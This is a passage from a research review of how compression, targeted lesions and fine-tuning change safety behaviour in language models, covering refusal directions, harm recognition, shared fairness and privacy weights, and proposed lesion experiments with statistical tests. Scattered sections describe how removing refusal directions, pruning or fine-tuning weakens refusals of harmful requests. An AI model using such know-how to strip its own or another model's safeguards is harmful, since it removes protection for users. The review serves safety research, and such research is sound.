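The cosines for pruned models are also hard to interpret, because they often compare directions from different places in the model. In Llama-2, the original direction comes from layer 14 and the direction after magnitude pruning comes from layer 12. The directions at those two layers could differ even in an undamaged model. Comparing the models at the same layer and token position would show how much pruning itself changed the direction.

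For quantization, Chhabra and Khalili report no attack results of their own and rely on earlier studies for the claim that quantized models are safer. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, supplies some of the missing evidence, and it counts against their explanation. He tested 11 copies of small models, with up to about seven billion weights, quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Yet in all 11, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, and it had changed no more in the copies that lost refusals than in the others.

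A model can therefore lose refusals without much change in its refusal direction. One possible reason is that cosine similarity ignores length. If harmful prompts push the activations half as far along the direction as before, the cosine is still 1, but the push may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Kadadekar suggests measuring the size of this push in future work.

Compressing the prompt instead of the model has a similar effect. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) estimated a refusal direction at each layer of two models, then measured how far harmful prompts moved the activations along it. Full prompts produced a strong positive value, and compressed versions of the same prompts produced a negative one, close to the values for prompts the models answer.

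The way Chhabra and Khalili count refusals is also a problem. They search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot", so gibberish counts as a successful attack. Kadadekar found that phrase matching and an AI judge gave refusal rates that differed by as much as 65 percentage points for one model.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much incoherent replies can affect safety measurements. After Wanda removed half the targeted weights in LLaVA-13B, a model that reads images and text, coherent refusals fell from 39% to 22%. Harmful answers also fell, from 61% to 56%, because the other 22% of replies were now incoherent. Phrase matching could have wrongly counted many of those as harmful.

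Elluru and colleagues support part of Chhabra and Khalili's account. In the image-processing parts of two smaller models, the internal features that survived pruning had rotated much more than those that survived quantization. Their average cosines with the original features were 0.10 and 0.47 after pruning, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 after quantization. The features came from questions about colour and size, so this result shows that pruning can rotate a model's features, but not that the rotation makes the model stop refusing.

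### The proposed repair

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to restore refusal in pruned models. Their method, AIRD, edits the weights of one layer so that its output points slightly more along the original model's refusal direction.

The repair helped in most tests. In the Llama-2 copy pruned with ordinary data, it cut the success rate of the added strings by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The rate for the original model was 9%. The repair did less for the magnitude-pruned copy, which still answered about 48% of plain harmful requests, down from 60%. Accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most two points.

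At least one entry in the results table looks wrong. It gives an 18.4% reduction in a rate of 1%, which is impossible with one answer to each of 100 prompts. A reduction of 18.4% fits the next column exactly, so the two entries may have been swapped.

The repair is useful, but it doesn't show that a shifted direction caused the loss. The sufficiency test showed that pushing activations along a refusal direction makes a model refuse more, whatever state it is in, so the repair could work even if something else caused the loss. A better test would apply the same edit to the original model and to quantized copies whose direction had not moved. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, which the general benchmarks don't measure.

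### One direction or several?

Later research found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for groups of perpendicular directions where any positive combination also controls refusal. It found groups of up to five directions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

This suggests another explanation for the shift after pruning. If the original model already had several directions that could control refusal, pruning might have changed which one the search found to be strongest. Researchers could check this by using the pruned model's direction in the necessity and sufficiency tests on the original model.

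*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals related to harm, to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and the harm-related directions were the most alike.

At the reported strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Some directions produced refusals worded as moral objections, while others produced statements of confusion. The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem, because differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything.

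Their removal tests are more informative. Removing the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals in a mixed set of prompts, but removing one direction estimated from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. If each kind had its own mechanism, removing one direction should not have reversed so many refusals. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into simpler features and found a small core common to all the kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to one or a few.

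Over-refusal may be a partial exception. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found that activations for harmless prompts the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for prompts it answered. A safety score that averages refusal with over-refusal, as UNICOMP's does, may therefore combine two behaviors that differ inside the model as well as on the benchmark.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

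Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, addressed the ambiguity in what the refusal direction means. They separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting markers, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

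Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

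The cake example alone cannot show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because a direction that only encouraged the word "No" would give the same result. For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which fits that explanation. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by prompting words of refusal. The experiment is still good evidence that the two directions do different things, but the name "refusal direction" may overstate what that direction does.

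When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representation of harmfulness barely changed. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful instructions while still recognizing that they are harmful. This is a single dissociation, but it is more informative than a benchmark score because it was measured inside the model.

*HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. The directions look more separate in some layers than in others, and in Llama-3.1-8B they differ most in the late layers. Two capacities may therefore share a mechanism in one part of a network but not in another.

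How a model recognizes harm seems to depend on the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differed more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, found that types of harm occupy related regions but don't share a single direction. These results fit the earlier example of a model that recognizes requests for weapons and for phone numbers separately but refuses both through a common step. However, none of these studies tested that pair.

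*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the comparison to moral judgement and reports that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement uses much more of what the model represents about right and wrong. In the one model it tested causally, the refusal and moral judgement directions had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, but 5% of its chance comparisons exceeded 0.41, so the test could easily have missed a moderate overlap.

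### Weights shared by fairness and privacy

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, provide the most direct evidence about two of the four capacities. They noticed that training models to handle privacy better made them worse at fairness, and suspected that both depended on some of the same "neurons". They use this word for individual weights. To find the shared ones, they gave each weight *w* an importance score, averaged over sample questions and answers:

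importance = |*w* × gradient of the loss|

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the sample answer, and the gradient is how fast the loss changes as *w* changes. The product of *w* and the gradient estimates how much the loss would change if *w* became zero. For instance, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. Unlike Wanda's score, this one depends on the answer as well as the input.

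Qian and colleagues listed the highest-scoring weights for fairness and for privacy. They then set the weights on both lists to zero, except those that were also important for general ability. In their main experiments, each list contained only one in every two million weights, or about 22 in a typical matrix of the layers they edited in Llama-2-7B.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each model handled acceptably, according to an automatic judge. "Trained" models had further training on both fairness and privacy examples.

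| Model | Fairness: original | Trained | Shared weights zeroed | Privacy: original | Trained | Shared weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8 | 54.2 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.0 | 40.5 | 57.8 | 37.6 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 73.9 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 67.6 | 84.3 |

Zeroing the shared weights improved both scores in all four models and hardly affected general benchmarks. Zeroing randomly chosen weights did not have this effect. So a very small set of weights influences both scores.

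Surprisingly, removing weights important for fairness and privacy improved both. This is possible because the importance score ignores the sign of the change, so a high-scoring weight may work against good answers. The usual inference from damage does not allow for a lesion that improves performance, as this one did.

It is less clear what the shared weights do. After the change, Qwen2-7B answered both kinds of question with "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Since refusals can raise both scores, the weights may affect a general tendency to refuse rather than anything specific to fairness or privacy.

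Two further results fit this explanation. Qian and colleagues repeated the procedure with privacy and safety, and both scores again rose in all three models they tested. The original procedure also worked when the sample answers were unfair or invaded someone's privacy, so it doesn't seem to need examples of good behaviour. Researchers could separate fairness and privacy from refusal by zeroing the same weights and scoring the models on questions where refusing is wrong.

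In the same experiments, training Qwen2-7B for privacy raised its privacy score from 74.1% to 82.7% but lowered its safety score, based on requests for toxic content, from 67.2% to 45.0%. The scores for Mistral and Vicuna changed in the same directions. These changes suggest that privacy and refusal may share a mechanism, but the evidence is weak, as it is for the side effects of mathematics training that Asante and colleagues found.

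Other studies of "privacy neurons" concern a different capacity, the recitation of memorized personal data. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) found units that contribute to it in two small GPT-Neo models. Switching them off greatly reduced the leaks while preserving the models' ability to predict other text. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) found such units in three models, where they made up 2.7% to 4.5% of all neurons. Because these units cause leaks, damaging them improves privacy, which fits the finding that low-rank factorization reduces the leakage of training data. Neither study shows how a model protects details that a user has just given it.

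### Safety weights and general ability

The parts of a language model that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for general ability. When *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) removed the parts of models it ranked most important for safety, general ability collapsed too. Removing only the top one of 4,096 components from the weight matrices cut accuracy on general tasks to 38%. But a sparse set of safety-specific weights remained when the researchers set aside everything that also mattered for general ability.

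In the same study, the activations of more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but this measure couldn't be used to identify the parts that safety depended on. Far more of the network carries information about harm than refusal seems to need, so finding that information in a component doesn't show that refusal depends on it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90% of safety performance by changing the activations of about 5% of a model's neurons. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but the two capacities required different activation patterns. Damage to shared neurons could therefore affect one capacity more than the other, as in Plaut's reading network, so unequal damage would not by itself show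 that the capacities have separate mechanisms.

Elluru and colleagues tested whether pruning the 30 components of LLaVA-13B that appeared most important for refusal would reduce refusals more than pruning 30 random ones. After they pruned half the weights in each of the selected components, the model gave coherent refusals to 32.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.6% after random pruning. Pruning only the component with the strongest apparent effect, which passes image information to the language model, left refusals at 35.8%, close to the original 39.0%.

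This result could still be consistent with the discovery of safety-specific weights. Each of these components contains many weights, and Wanda may have kept the few that matter for refusal. Other components could also have compensated. But the result suggests that even a well-targeted lesion may reveal little if it is too coarse.

Kadadekar found that safety-related neurons, meaning those that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. This was true across the quantized models in general, so it doesn't explain why some models lost most of their refusals and others did not.

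### The evidence for each pair

The table compares the internal evidence with the compression results for each pair of capacities. It also includes two comparisons within or beyond the four capacities, because researchers have studied them more closely. The last column lists measurements that no study discussed here has made.

| Pair | Internal evidence | What compression suggests | Not yet measured |
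|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and privacy | Zeroing a few shared weights raised both scores, perhaps by increasing refusals | Leaks can increase without a loss of refusals | Whether the refusal direction controls answers to requests for personal details |
| Refusal and fairness | Only indirect: zeroing weights shared by fairness and privacy also increased apologies and refusals | Refusals change fairness scores, which hides any deeper link | Whether changing the refusal direction changes stereotyped answers |
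| Refusal and robustness | None | Both fell in one 3-bit model that had stopped following instructions well | Whether the same weights matter for both |
| Privacy and fairness | A few weights influence both scores in four models | No consistent pattern | Whether those weights still matter when refusals don't count as success |
| Privacy and robustness | None | Factorization changes both, but guessing may explain the robustness gains | Any internal overlap |
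| Fairness and robustness | Layer attribution for robustness only | A large crossover in Llama, probably due to how the benchmark scores fairness | The same attribution for fairness, in original and compressed models |
| Refusal and general ability | Large overlap, plus a sparse set of safety-specific weights | Refusal can collapse while text quality holds steady | How much of the damage falls on the safety-specific weights |
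| Recognizing harm and refusing | Separate directions in several model families | Benchmarks of refusal cannot tell which one failed | Whether compressed models that stop refusing still recognize harm |

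## What experiment could tell shared mechanisms from separate ones?

A better experiment would damage specific weights instead of the whole model, and compare the effects with those of equally severe damage to other weights. If damage aimed at refusal weakens privacy more than the comparison damage does, the two capacities probably share something more specific than general competence. Researchers who model aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, already make targeted lesions in language models, and their results show which controls matter.

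### Does the site of a lesion matter?

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues damaged five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion set roughly 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. An AI judge then checked the models' answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or made-up words, taken from a clinical test.

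Lesions in feed-forward layers, which process each word's activations separately, made answers vague, formulaic or off topic more often than lesions in attention layers did. Damage to the earliest layers caused the most grammatical symptoms, while damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

Attention and feed-forward lesions produce different symptoms, but the difference is small. Roll and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates was 3.7 percentage points, about the same as the effect of one step in severity. They also trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of lesion apart by their symptoms. It was right about 55% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. The site of a lesion therefore affects the average result over hundreds of lesions, but the symptoms of a single damaged copy are very weak evidence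 of where the damage is.

Their controls are more thorough than those in most compression studies. They repeated some partial lesions with different random choices of weights, and replaced weights with an average value instead of zero. To check that feed-forward lesions were not simply more severe, they removed differences in the total number of symptoms, and 3.2 of the 3.7 points remained.

One control, which is harder to interpret, matched attention and feed-forward lesions in two models by how much each changed the next-word probabilities and the final activations. The matched lesions still differed by a median of 27 points. That is much larger than 3.7, but chance could account for much of it because the control compares single lesions tested on only 20 prompts. Pairs of attention lesions matched in the same way would give a baseline.

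Roll and colleagues also warn that a lesion can put a model into a state that never occurred in training. If deleting a matrix makes a model answer harmful requests, the matrix may normally contribute to refusal. But deleting it may also produce activations so unlike those in training that later layers fail. Compression has an advantage here because rounding a weight usually leaves it close to its original value.

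### What should a lesion be compared with?

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* compared two kinds of targeted lesion. The first removed the 1% of weights that mattered most across English, Chinese and French, taking the same share from each component in every layer. This reduced the models' ability to predict listeners' brain activity by 60%. The second removed weights that mattered especially for one language, which worsened predictions most for native speakers of that language. Refusal and privacy might likewise depend on a shared core of weights and some specialized ones.

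The researchers also removed the same number of weights at random, which did less harm than removing the core. This shows that a lesion's effect depends on which weights it removes, but not that the core is specifically needed to predict brain activity. In one model, the core lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and a model that can no longer handle language will do badly at almost anything. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest testing several levels of damage and comparing models that have lost the same amount of general ability.

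Random lesions of equal size can also be too weak a comparison. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) gives an example in which targeted damage to 2% of a model's components reduced its reply to "How are you today?" to fragments or repetition, while random damage of the same size left the reply coherent. Almost any effective lesion would seem special compared with damage that has so little effect. Researchers therefore also need random lesions large enough to lower general performance as much as the targeted ones do.

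### Do the effects carry over to new prompts?

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how a search for lesions can mislead. The researchers looked for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model sound like a person with aphasia when it told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. They wanted one set to produce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and another to produce Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense.

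Across 13 pairs of lesions, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared 517 heads, three times as many as expected by chance. The comparison with chance is necessary because any two long lists of heads will overlap somewhat.

On other prompts, the lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. They did damage language in general, and the median number of correct answers on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The search had found heads that produced a particular kind of answer to one prompt, not heads responsible for a general language ability.

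A researcher could easily make the same mistake with refusal by testing the lesion on the prompts used to choose the "refusal weights". The result may then apply only to those prompts. The final scores should come from different prompts, preferably from a different benchmark.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) made targeted lesions for two goals closer to the capacities discussed here, helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models score possible answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained some small reward models to prefer helpful answers, some to prefer harmless ones and some to do both, then disabled the neurons that were most active for each goal.

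In the harmless models, the lesion lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpful models, the corresponding lesion lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by about 5. This looks like a double dissociation, but the two lesions were in differently trained models, which might have differed before the damage.

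The gains also may not show that the lesion made the models more helpful. In one test, the models had to choose the better of two answers. After the lesion, the harmless models' accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% when the better answer was a refusal, and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% when it was a helpful reply. Both scores moved towards 50%, the score expected from guessing, so the lesion may have only made the models less certain in all their choices.

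The results for models trained on both goals are more useful, because all the lesions start from the same kind of model.

| Neurons disabled | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Important for both goals | −10.00 | −4.40 |
| Important for harmlessness only | −1.18 | −0.76 |
| Important for helpfulness only | 0.00 | −0.83 |

The last two rows technically form a crossover, but the difference on helpfulness is only 0.07 points. Both goals seem to depend mainly on the shared neurons. But the shared set was about twice as large as either of the others, which may explain part of its effect. Equal-sized sets would have made a fairer comparison.

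### Scores that separate refusal from inability

A test of the four alignment capacities should begin with better scores. Each test of refusal, privacy or fairness needs some prompts where the protective response is right and similar prompts where it is wrong:

- For refusal, harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alike.
- For privacy, personal details that a user wants kept secret and details that the user has agreed to share.
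- For fairness, questions about people that lack the information needed to answer, and the same questions with that information added.

A model that refuses everything, or one that produces gibberish, will then fail at least half of each test. For robustness, the researcher can instead take the questions that a damaged copy answers correctly in their original wording and measure its accuracy on altered versions of them. A copy that guesses will then score near chance rather than appearing perfectly stable.

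A standard measure from psychology can combine the two kinds of prompt. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones it refuses. The score is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, *d*′ is 1.64 + 1.64, or about 3.3. If compression merely makes the model more willing to answer, the two rates might fall to 74% and 0.4%. The score is still about 3.3, because the model distinguishes the two kinds of request as well as before. A model that can't tell them apart scores 0.

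This is exact only if the model's internal evidence of harm follows two bell curves of equal width, so the researcher should also publish both refusal rates. The researcher should count nonsensical replies separately. In the fairness test, *d*′ measures whether a model notices missing information, so the researcher should separately report the share of wrong answers that follow a stereotype.

### Making and matching the lesions

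The researcher next chooses the sites to damage. The site for each capacity consists of the weights that matter most on one set of prompts, with the same number taken from each matrix in every layer. Larger models need the damage spread out in this way. Roll and colleagues found that removing one component from a single layer of a seven-billion-weight model caused no detectable symptoms. Each pair of capacities also needs a site, consisting of weights that rank highly for both, which gives ten sites of equal size in total.

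The researcher then compresses only the weights at one site. All the lesions should use the same method, such as rounding, because using two types of damage can produce a crossover by itself. The researcher needs at least three levels of damage because a mild lesion may not affect an easy test, while a severe one may reduce every score to chance.

The experiment should compare copies with equal general performance. If the refusal lesion lowers a model's score on a knowledge exam by two points, it should be compared with a privacy lesion that lowers the score by the same amount. Otherwise the more damaged copy may do worse on everything. Matching removes some information about how much each capacity depends on general ability, but the experiment is meant to find what the capacities share beyond that.

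Methods that use calibration data should be run with several text samples, because changing the sample can change a score by more than five points. The ranking of important weights should also be repeated with new prompts.

The experiment needs more than one model. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested one model with 50 random versions of the same damage, at ten levels of noise in each of 40 layers. The results from one half of the versions correlated almost perfectly with those from the other half. The results therefore didn't depend on the particular random noise used, but another model might still give a different result. Stating predictions before testing, as they did, is also worthwhile. They used the fact that the model has no system for producing speech sounds to predict which naming errors it should share with patients.

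### Testing for a crossover

The first analysis is a state-trace plot of every lesion, to see whether one rising curve fits all the points within their margins of error. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) disabled each hidden unit in turn and plotted every result, with one kind of error against another. All the points lay close to the diagonal and on the same side of it, which suggested a single dissociation. Looking at only two striking units could have missed that pattern.

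Rejecting a single curve is only a first step, because damage at two different sites will rarely follow exactly the same path. The researcher also needs to know whether the targeted lesions separate the capacities more than random ones do. Let *R*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> be the refusal and privacy scores after a lesion at the refusal site, and *R*<sub>B</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> the scores after one at the privacy site, all as percentages of the original model's scores. Then

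*T* = the smaller of (*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) and (*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub>)

*T* is positive only if there is a crossover in the expected direction, and it is large only if both differences are large. The researcher calculates *T* for many pairs of random lesions with the same general performance as the targeted ones. If *b* of *n* random pairs have a *T* at least as large as the targeted pair's, the p-value is

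*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *n*)

Testing each of the six pairs of capacities at the usual 5% level would give a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Dividing 5% by six lowers the threshold to 0.83%, or 1 in 120, which requires at least 119 random pairs. Without such a correction, running many tests will usually produce at least one false positive. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports 300 double-dissociation tests, of which one passed, so that result is weak evidence for the pair it concerns.

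The number of models also matters. If all *n* models show the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives *p* = 2/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The 5% threshold therefore requires at least six models, and the stricter one requires eight. Roll and colleagues treated each of their five models as one observation and got a p-value of 0.09, even though all five agreed.

The whole procedure also needs to be tested on cases where the answer is known. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applied an index of double dissociation to small networks, using pairs of tasks that ranged from fully separable to fully shared. A researcher could split one refusal benchmark into two halves and treat them as different capacities. If the procedure finds separate mechanisms for them, it is too sensitive. The researcher could also test a pair that should be largely separate, such as French grammar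 and arithmetic. Finding no separation there would mean the procedure is not sensitive enough.

This experiment would be large but possible. Ten sites, three damage levels and five calibration samples make 150 targeted lesions per model. Adding 238 random lesions for the 119 pairs brings the total to 388 per model, or about 3,100 damaged copies across eight models. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions, although in smaller models.

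### An invented example

The table shows what this design might find for refusal and privacy. Site A contains the weights that matter most for refusal, and site B those that matter most for privacy. Each entry gives the refusal score and then the privacy score, as a percentage of the original. At each level, the two lesions leave the model with the same general performance. **All the numbers are invented.**

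| Lesion | One shared resource | Partial overlap | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, mild | 80, 64 | 86, 94 | 80, 100 |
| Site A, moderate | 60, 36 | 65, 85 | 50, 100 |
| Site A, severe | 40, 16 | 44, 76 | 20, 100 |
| Site B, mild | 90, 81 | 94, 86 | 100, 80 |
| Site B, moderate | 70, 49 | 85, 65 | 100, 50 |
| Site B, severe | 50, 25 | 76, 44 | 100, 20 |

In the first column of scores, both capacities draw on one resource, *r*. The refusal score is 100*r* and the privacy score is 100*r*². The six copies rank in the same order on both scores and lie on one curve, because the lesions differ only in how much of the resource they remove. The privacy score always falls further than the refusal score, so each copy taken alone looks like evidence of a dissociation.

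In the second, the model has two parts, site A and site B. Refusal depends 70% on site A and 30% on site B, and privacy the reverse. Each lesion damages only one site, leaving 80%, 50% or 20% of it intact. At every level, a lesion at site A harms refusal more than privacy, and a lesion at site B harms privacy more than refusal, so there is a crossover. But each lesion harms both capacities. The most severe lesion at site A lowers refusal by 56 points and privacy by 24.

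In the third, each capacity depends on its own part, so a lesion has no effect on the other capacity at any level.

The three patterns are easy to tell apart, but each has more than one possible cause. The partial-overlap scores could also come from an inaccurate lesion of separate mechanisms. If the severe lesion at site A destroyed 56% of the refusal mechanism and, by accident, 24% of the privacy mechanism, the scores would again be 44 and 76. To distinguish these causes, the researcher could try to choose the lesioned weights more precisely. If the harm to privacy keeps shrinking as the choice improves, the cause was probably inaccuracy, but if the harm levels off, overlap becomes more likely.

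Likewise, two separate mechanisms could produce one curve if every lesion damages them together, perhaps because their weights are mixed throughout the same matrices. Smaller lesions might damage one without the other, but if they didn't, that would not prove there is only one mechanism.

Even the clean pattern for separate mechanisms doesn't show that the capacities share nothing. Both might need a third set of weights that neither lesion touched, such as those that put a refusal into words. The design therefore also lesions weights that matter for both capacities. If this harms both more than random lesions of equal severity do, the capacities share something, even though other lesions can separate them.

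### Restoring the weights

A second test reverses the procedure. The researcher compresses the whole model, restores the original weights at one site and checks which capacities recover. The damage has to extend beyond that site, because restoring the only damaged weights would recreate the original model.

In the invented example, suppose compression halves both parts of the model. Refusal and privacy then both score 50, whether their mechanisms are separate or partly overlap. If they are separate, restoring site A raises refusal to 100 and leaves privacy at 50. If they overlap as in the table, refusal rises to 85 and privacy to 65. The researcher must also restore the same number of randomly chosen weights as a control, because restoring any large part of a damaged model may help with everything.

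Two studies have done part of this with compressed models. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restored a small number of neurons important for safety in pruned models that read images and text. This generally recovered more than 27% of the lost safety, but only about 14% in two of the models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) kept the 60% of weights most important for either fairness or safety at full precision during quantization. Protecting the fairness weights generally maintained or improved fairness, and protecting the safety weights improved safety.

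These results show that engineers can protect or recover a capacity by sparing selected weights from compression. To test for shared mechanisms, they would need to measure how much safety improves when they protect the weights for fairness, and vice versa. They would also need to compare these results with protecting random weights, because keeping 60% of a model at full precision might help a great deal even if the weights were chosen at random.

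If two capacities recover together, that does not prove they share a specific mechanism, because a general repair can restore many capacities at once whether or not they share one. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a method that repairs models damaged by further training. It removes the part of the weight changes that resembles random noise. Although the method was not designed to restore refusal, in Llama models with weakened refusal it restored most of what was lost, along with other damaged abilities.

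A test of whether a model has been restored also needs to check that its answers make sense, because a symptom can disappear when the output becomes gibberish. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tried to undo its lesions by removing the direction in the activations associated with each type of aphasia. In 53 of 54 cases, the answers no longer resembled that type, but in 52 of those cases they were gibberish. Removing random directions eliminated the symptoms almost as well.

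### A partial test on safety, fairness and privacy

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure on three of the four capacities in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, but they damaged the models through training instead of compression. They trained 18 models to reduce one risk, such as harmful answers, biased answers or leaks of private data, and added 14 similar models released by other researchers. In 77% of 166 comparisons, the training significantly changed a different risk, more often for the worse.

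They then looked for shared neurons in seven of these cases. For each risk, they ranked neurons by their effect on a word that signals risky behaviour, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. They raised and lowered the activation of each neuron that ranked highly for both risks. Changing some of these neurons reduced one risk while increasing the other.

One case links privacy with refusal. After a Llama model with about a billion weights was trained to forget private data, the average probability that it would begin a reply to a harmful request with "Sure" rose from 0.238 to 0.309. When Meng and colleagues restored the original activations of 83 shared neurons, out of about 131,000, the probability fell to 0.241, reversing 95% of the increase. In the other four cases where the training had increased a second risk, restoration reversed between 22% and 84% of the increase. Restoring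 random neurons from the same layers, matched for their usual activation, had less effect.

They also repeated the privacy training with the weights of those 83 neurons frozen. The model failed to refuse 37% of harmful requests originally, 50% after the ordinary training, and 42% after training with the neurons frozen. This is better evidence than the change in one word's probability, because it measures whether the model refused.

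The result makes it quite plausible that privacy training and refusal involve some of the same neurons in that model. It doesn't show that shared neurons matter more than neurons important for refusal alone, because Meng and colleagues compared the shared neurons with random ones. They chose the seven cases for detailed study, and only one tested whether privacy training increased compliance with harmful requests. They measured recovery only for the second risk. A fuller test would check whether restoring the same neurons brings the private data back.

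### Is direct intervention enough?

For many questions, directly changing a model's activations takes less work and is more informative than making thousands of lesions. To find out whether the refusal direction also controls privacy, a researcher could repeat the necessity test with requests for private details and the sufficiency test with requests for details the model is free to share. This requires one direction, some random directions for comparison and two sets of prompts. Running this experiment in eight models would still be far less work than the lesion design.

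Direct changes may also generalize better than lesions. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, adding a direction for one type of aphasia produced that type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, according to an automatic classifier. Lesions in the same models produced it in 1 of 139.

But a shared direction doesn't show that two capacities depend on the same weights. Different weights might produce activations along the same direction, and compression could damage one set and spare the other. A search for single directions would also miss a mechanism that takes a more complicated form. The lesion design tests the weights themselves, and its restoration step shows whether repairing one capacity is likely to change another.

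Testing directions for all six pairs first would be sensible. The larger experiment would then be most useful for pairs in which changing one capacity's direction affects the other, or in which an engineer plans to repair one capacity and needs to know whether the other will change.
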